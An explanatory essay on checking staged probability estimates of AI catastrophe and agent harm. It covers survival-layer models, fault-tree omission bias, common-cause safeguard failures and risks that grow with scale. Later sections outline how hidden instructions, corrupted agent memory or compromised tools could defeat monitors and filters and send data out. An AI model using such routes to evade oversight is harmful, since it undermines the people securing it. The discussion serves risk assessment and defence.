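People's preference for moderate probabilities can have the same effect. The rebuttal to Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, because 99% feels reasonable for a distant year. These estimates imply a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. The person may have no reason to prefer 99% to 99.9%, but with 99.9% the chance of catastrophe would be about 10%.

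Many real risks combine "and" conditions with "or" conditions. A single AI project might cause a catastrophe only if several things went wrong together, but any one of many projects could cause one. If each of ten projects has a 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40% if their outcomes are independent, but only 5% if they all succeed or fail together.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, which first appeared in a journal in 2025, started from survival and asked what could save humanity. They described four layers of safety:

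- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity.

Destruction requires all four layers to fail. They estimated each layer's chance of success on the assumption that the earlier layers had failed, so they could multiply the chances of failure by the chain rule. They worked out the result for several imaginary people:

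| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, even though their estimates for each layer differ by only a factor of nine. Multiplying the estimates magnifies disagreement between people who are consistently optimistic or consistently pessimistic.

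These results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years rather than the decades to 2070, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

They use the model to argue that the risk is significant, probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together give humanity at most an 80% chance of survival, alignment and oversight must save humanity in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%. They consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable because each layer faces serious difficulties.

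That is a useful challenge to someone who dismisses the risk without saying what would prevent it. But it takes only slightly more optimistic estimates to fall below the 5% threshold. A moderate optimist who gave each layer 53% instead of 50% would be below it, and one who gave each layer 60% would get 2.6%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, showed how much the result depends on how people fill in the model. People may well use AI to oversee AI, and such oversight fails if the overseeing AI is not aligned. If half of the chance that oversight succeeds depends on these methods, that chance is 25% after alignment has failed, rather than the 50% we might assume if we knew nothing about the layer. Changing only this conditional figure, for the last layer, raises the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%.

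Adding layers has the opposite effect. Cappelen and colleagues mention adding an option for "other survival stories". Grossi calculates that if this option gets 50%, the estimated risk halves to 3.1%. If the option turns out to contain four separate stories and each gets 50%, the estimate falls to 0.39%, although humanity is no safer. To be consistent, someone who gave "other stories" 50% overall would have to give each of the four only about 16%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't put a sensible number on the unknown stories, so any estimate should come with its assumptions about them.

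### Checking a staged estimate

Someone who has made a staged estimate, or has to judge one, can check it as follows.

1. **Say what the product measures.** Decide whether the list gives a ceiling, a floor or the probability of the harm itself. If a stage is optional, estimate the probability of reaching the harm without it and add that.
2. **Estimate the whole directly**, before looking at the product. Suppose the direct estimate is 20% and six stages give 5%. The stages then average about 61%, and they would have to average about 76% to reach 20%. Ask which of the two is easier to believe. The direct estimate may be the one that needs to change, because people can overlook requirements when they judge the whole at once.
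3. **Write down why the earlier stages came true.** For each stage, describe the most likely world in which everything before it has happened, then estimate the stage in that world. If the figure is the same as it would have been with no earlier stages, give a reason.
4. **Look for a shared cause.** Name one fact that would affect several stages, such as how carefully developers work. Estimate all the stages once for each version of that fact, multiply within each version, and average the products according to how likely the versions are.
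5. **Regroup the stages.** Merge six into three, or split one into two, and estimate again. Carlsmith's three-premise version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every future that the six-premise version covers and some others. Its probability cannot be lower, yet it comes to 4.6% against 5.1%. Carlsmith treats differences of this size as noise, but a large gap would mean that some of the figures contradict one another. It is best to have someone who has not seen the first version do the regrouping, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent.
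6. **Turn the question round.** Estimate the chance of escaping at each stage as well as the chance of failing. Anyone who gives 40% for failure and 40% for escape has to revise one of them.
7. **Question the moderate figures.** For every stage between 30% and 70%, ask whether the evidence points there or whether the number merely felt safe. Allow 98% or 2% where there are good grounds for it.
8. **Multiply before averaging** when several people have given estimates.
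9. **Report a range**, along with the stages that matter most to it. Combining all the lowest figures and then all the highest gives the widest range, which is realistic if a person who is wrong about one stage is likely to be wrong in the same direction about the others.

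## Risks that a list of required conditions leaves out

A staged estimate can pass all of these checks and still be too low. The harm may happen in a way nobody listed, one fault may disable several safeguards together, or a small risk may be repeated millions of times. The conditions can also become more common after the estimate, sometimes because an attacker creates them.

### Paths that nobody listed

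Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance by the one path on their list, and has missed an independent path that also has a 5% chance. The chance of catastrophe by at least one of the two is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

The forecaster has reported about half the true risk, although the figure for the listed path is correct.

People are bad at judging how much belongs under "everything else", so adding that item to a list doesn't reliably account for what the list leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments they published in 1978, in which students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that were missing three of the six named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every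 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Someone who noticed what was missing would have added its share to "other". The last column shows how large "other" would then have been, based on the estimates of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed |
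|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students raised their figure for "other" by far too little. The first group with a shortened tree moved only 16% of the missing share into it, and the second moved 28%. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 41%, but they still overlooked most of the missing share. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh.

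In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This finding matters more for risk estimates because leaving out causes can lower people's estimate of the total risk, as well as distort how they divide it among causes.

Later studies mostly support the finding but differ on why it happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and found that people mainly overlook causes that the tree does not bring to mind. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. In the same study, people who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took this as a sign that few remained. Asking non-experts to brainstorm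 extra paths could therefore make them underestimate how many are still missing.

Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) offers another explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. If this is right, people who saw the full tree may have given too much to the branches that the other groups never saw. The "share needed" column comes from their estimates, not repair records, so it may be too high. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. A replication of a related experiment, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected.

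Repeated incidents or test results that fit none of the listed paths are a sign that the list is missing some. The tester can use them to estimate how much risk the list leaves out. Suppose somebody wrote a list in January, and 40 of the 50 incidents since then followed a listed path. If future harms resemble these incidents, the listed paths cover about 80% of the risk, so a 5% estimate based on those paths should become 5%/0.8, or about 6%. This works only if the list stays as it was in January, because a list that gains each new path as it appears will always cover every known incident.

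When there are no incidents to count, the tester has to rely on experts. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) points out that omissions are hard to find, yet many safety arguments depend on a complete list. An expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees for similar systems. Few such trees exist for a new kind of AI system.

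Even a complete list of paths can mislead readers if it shows only a small probability for each. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) used a story about an infection that 58% of people catch from flea bites. Some participants saw the 58% divided among seven kinds of flea, at around 8% each, and on average they judged infection less likely. Much of the difference came from a minority who gave very low answers, some of whom averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answer did not show this effect, so a report that lists several paths should state the total prominently.

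### One cause that defeats several safeguards

Suppose a harm requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01³ of cases, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause alone produces a joint failure in

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 5 in 10,000 cases. The risk is about 500 times higher, although each safeguard is as reliable as before.

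Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on the problem, beginning with guidance in a reactor safety study of 1975. The calculation above uses the simplest method, the beta-factor model. If Q is the chance that one safeguard fails, and β (beta) is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, the chance that all n safeguards fail is roughly

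βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first part covers the common cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. In the example, the second part is less than one in a million. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, describes a version that omits the second part.

Under this formula, adding safeguards can do little to reduce the risk. A fourth safeguard would reduce only the second part, so the risk would stay at about 5 in 10,000, whereas halving β would halve it. Zio (2025) gives a more extreme example in a lecture. If a component fails 20% of the time, an engineer needs 15 of them in parallel to bring the chance that all fail below one in ten billion. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 times, the system fails at least that often, which is about 300,000 times as often as one would calculate from the components alone.

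Multiplying unconditional probabilities for the stages of an argument makes the same mistake as assuming that backup systems fail independently, but with equipment people can often find the shared cause of failure by inspection. At Browns Ferry, a fire started by a candle damaged all five of the reactor's emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* lists four things that parts may share if they are likely to fail together. Each has a plausible equivalent among the safeguards on an AI agent:

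| What the parts share | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Design or manufacturer | The agent and the monitor that checks it use the same language model |
| Maintenance | One update changes the settings of every filter |
| Environment | All the safeguards run on the same cloud account |
| Service conditions | Every safeguard reads the same text, so one hidden instruction reaches them all |

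Parts that look different may still share a weakness. In 1998, a nuclear plant's motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Two AI monitors from different companies might also share a blind spot because they were trained on the same data.

Testers can estimate β by running the same attacks against all the safeguards and counting the joint failures. Suppose each of three filters misses 10 of 1,000 attacks. If the filters failed independently, we would expect almost no attacks to get past all three. If three attacks do, β is about 30%, because three of each filter's 10 misses are shared. If none do, the joint failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule. To support a joint failure rate of one in a million by testing alone, testers would need to run about three million attacks without a joint failure.

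Correcting for common causes can also overstate the risk. The beta-factor model assumes that the common cause defeats every safeguard, but it might leave one working. The NRC also found that some of its models placed the same emergency generator in several overlapping groups, which can count one shared failure more than once.

### Small chances repeated many times

If an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a certain harm in one session, a user with a single task can reasonably ignore it. A company that runs ten million sessions should expect about 100 harms:

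10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

This average does not depend on the sessions being independent, but if a single flaw links them, the company might see no harm for years and then thousands of cases in a week.

The same problem arises in road safety. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a fatal accident, and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident rises to roughly 1%, and the chance of a disabling injury to roughly 33%. Each safe trip without a belt also seems to confirm that the belt was unnecessary.

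In the experiment, 79 people, mostly students, saw either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Only 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures expected to wear one more. Support for compulsory protection was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. However, the single-trip group also read a short argument against seat belts, and the lifetime group read one for them, so the experiment can't show how much the figures themselves mattered. It also measured what people expected to do, not what they did.

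A risk estimate is suspect if it gives a probability of harm without specifying whether it is per session, per user or per year. Multiplying the probability per occasion by the number of occasions gives the expected number of harms, which the estimate should report. A company that wants to average less than one harm in ten million sessions needs the probability of harm per session to be below 1 in 10 million. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule would take about 30 million test sessions without harm.

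### Conditions that become common

An accurate risk estimate can be wrong a year later if the required conditions become more common. Suppose a harm requires an agent with three features, and 2% of agents have all three. If a popular product then turns on all three by default and the share rises to 60%, the risk per agent is 30 times higher, even though nobody has discovered a new attack.

Developers have commercial reasons to move in this direction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June briefing from an industry body, describes agents with broader access to tools, a growing range of outside data sources, and memory that lasts between sessions. It recommends restricting what agents can reach but warns that this may make them less useful. For example, an agent that updates a calendar daily from its user's inbox needs standing permission. Granting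 each permission for one task and then withdrawing it would be safer, but awkward for a job that recurs every day. The briefing is evidence of the trend, but it gives no figures for how many agents have all three features of Willison's trifecta.

Safeguards can also weaken with use. If a harm requires a person to approve a dangerous action, the estimate of its likelihood depends on how carefully people read the requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users may ignore approval requests or click through them, which could create an illusion of oversight. An approval rate measured in the first week may be a poor predictor of the rate in the hundredth week.

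People may take more risks once they feel protected. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage building on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before the dams. Similarly, a company that installs a filter against prompt injection might feel safe connecting its agents to the payroll system.

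An estimate that has no date or treats a product's default settings as fixed is likely to become outdated. The estimator should note who controls each condition and what would make it more common, then revise the figures whenever a default changes.

### Attackers who supply the missing condition

Many harms by AI agents involve no attacker, and ordinary frequencies can serve for those. But when somebody wants the harm to happen, the frequency of a condition says much less about the risk. If 1% of agents have every feature an attack needs, an agent picked at random is probably safe from it. An attacker who examines 300 such agents has a 95% chance of finding at least one that isn't:

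1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An attacker may also create a missing condition. The Frontier Model Forum describes how someone could gradually corrupt an agent's memory, so that a session contains the attacker's instructions even if it takes in no outside text. It also warns about compromised tools, which can both run malicious code and feed instructions to the agent. If such a tool can also reach outside addresses, compromising it gives the attacker two parts of the trifecta, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

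To account for attackers, the estimator can ask, for each condition, whether an attacker could choose targets that already meet it or bring it about. If so, that condition's probability should be close to 1 for any agent worth attacking. The estimate should then depend on the remaining conditions, which the defender controls. The attacker's skill and motivation still matter, but the estimator should treat them as one shared condition, because a person who can arrange one step can often arrange the next.

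### When the list can be trusted

Some claims that harm requires several conditions at once are sound. A microwave oven can expose someone to microwaves through its door only if the door is open and the magnetron, the part that produces the microwaves, is running. Switches called interlocks cut the power when the door opens. People are right to rely on the claim that exposure requires both conditions.

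1. **The paths are known to be complete.** Nothing else in the oven produces microwaves, and the magnetron can't run without power. The claim has to be about exposure through an open door, however. Microwaves can also leak past a damaged seal while the door is shut, and the interlock does nothing about that.
2. **At least one barrier is enforced and tested.** The switch interrupts the power whatever the oven's controls are doing, and an engineer can test it by opening the door.
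3. **The failures are independent, or someone has dealt with the exceptions.** US rules require at least two interlocks. A bent door might defeat both, so manufacturers have to consider the pair together. The rules also require a monitor that disables the oven if an interlock it watches has failed, so that one broken switch doesn't go unnoticed until the second one breaks.

Prevention depends mainly on the first two. Independence becomes essential when someone multiplies the failure rates of several barriers to get a very small rate of joint failure. Measuring that rate directly can remove the need to assume independence.

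Some safeguards for AI agents come close to an interlock. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, such as a classifier meant to recognise attacks, from deterministic ones, such as a limit on tools that the agent can't override, whatever text it reads. It cites a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A separate interpreter enforces the rules, so untrusted text can't silently change the commands, even if no model recognises the attack.

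A barrier must be enforced and must also cover every path, which Claude Cowork's list of approved addresses did not. An agent on a computer with no network connection cannot send data over a network, but its data could still leave if a person carried a file out.

A critic who dismisses a claim that harm requires several conditions at once because "there must be other paths" should be able to name one, or point to a history of surprises with similar systems. Such a history is usually easy to find for an AI system that people have used for only a few months, but the objection is weak for a door switch with a simple circuit and decades of use.

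Critics should also avoid correcting an estimate twice for the same problem. A fault that disables every safeguard could count as an unlisted path or as part of β, but counting it as both would overstate the risk.
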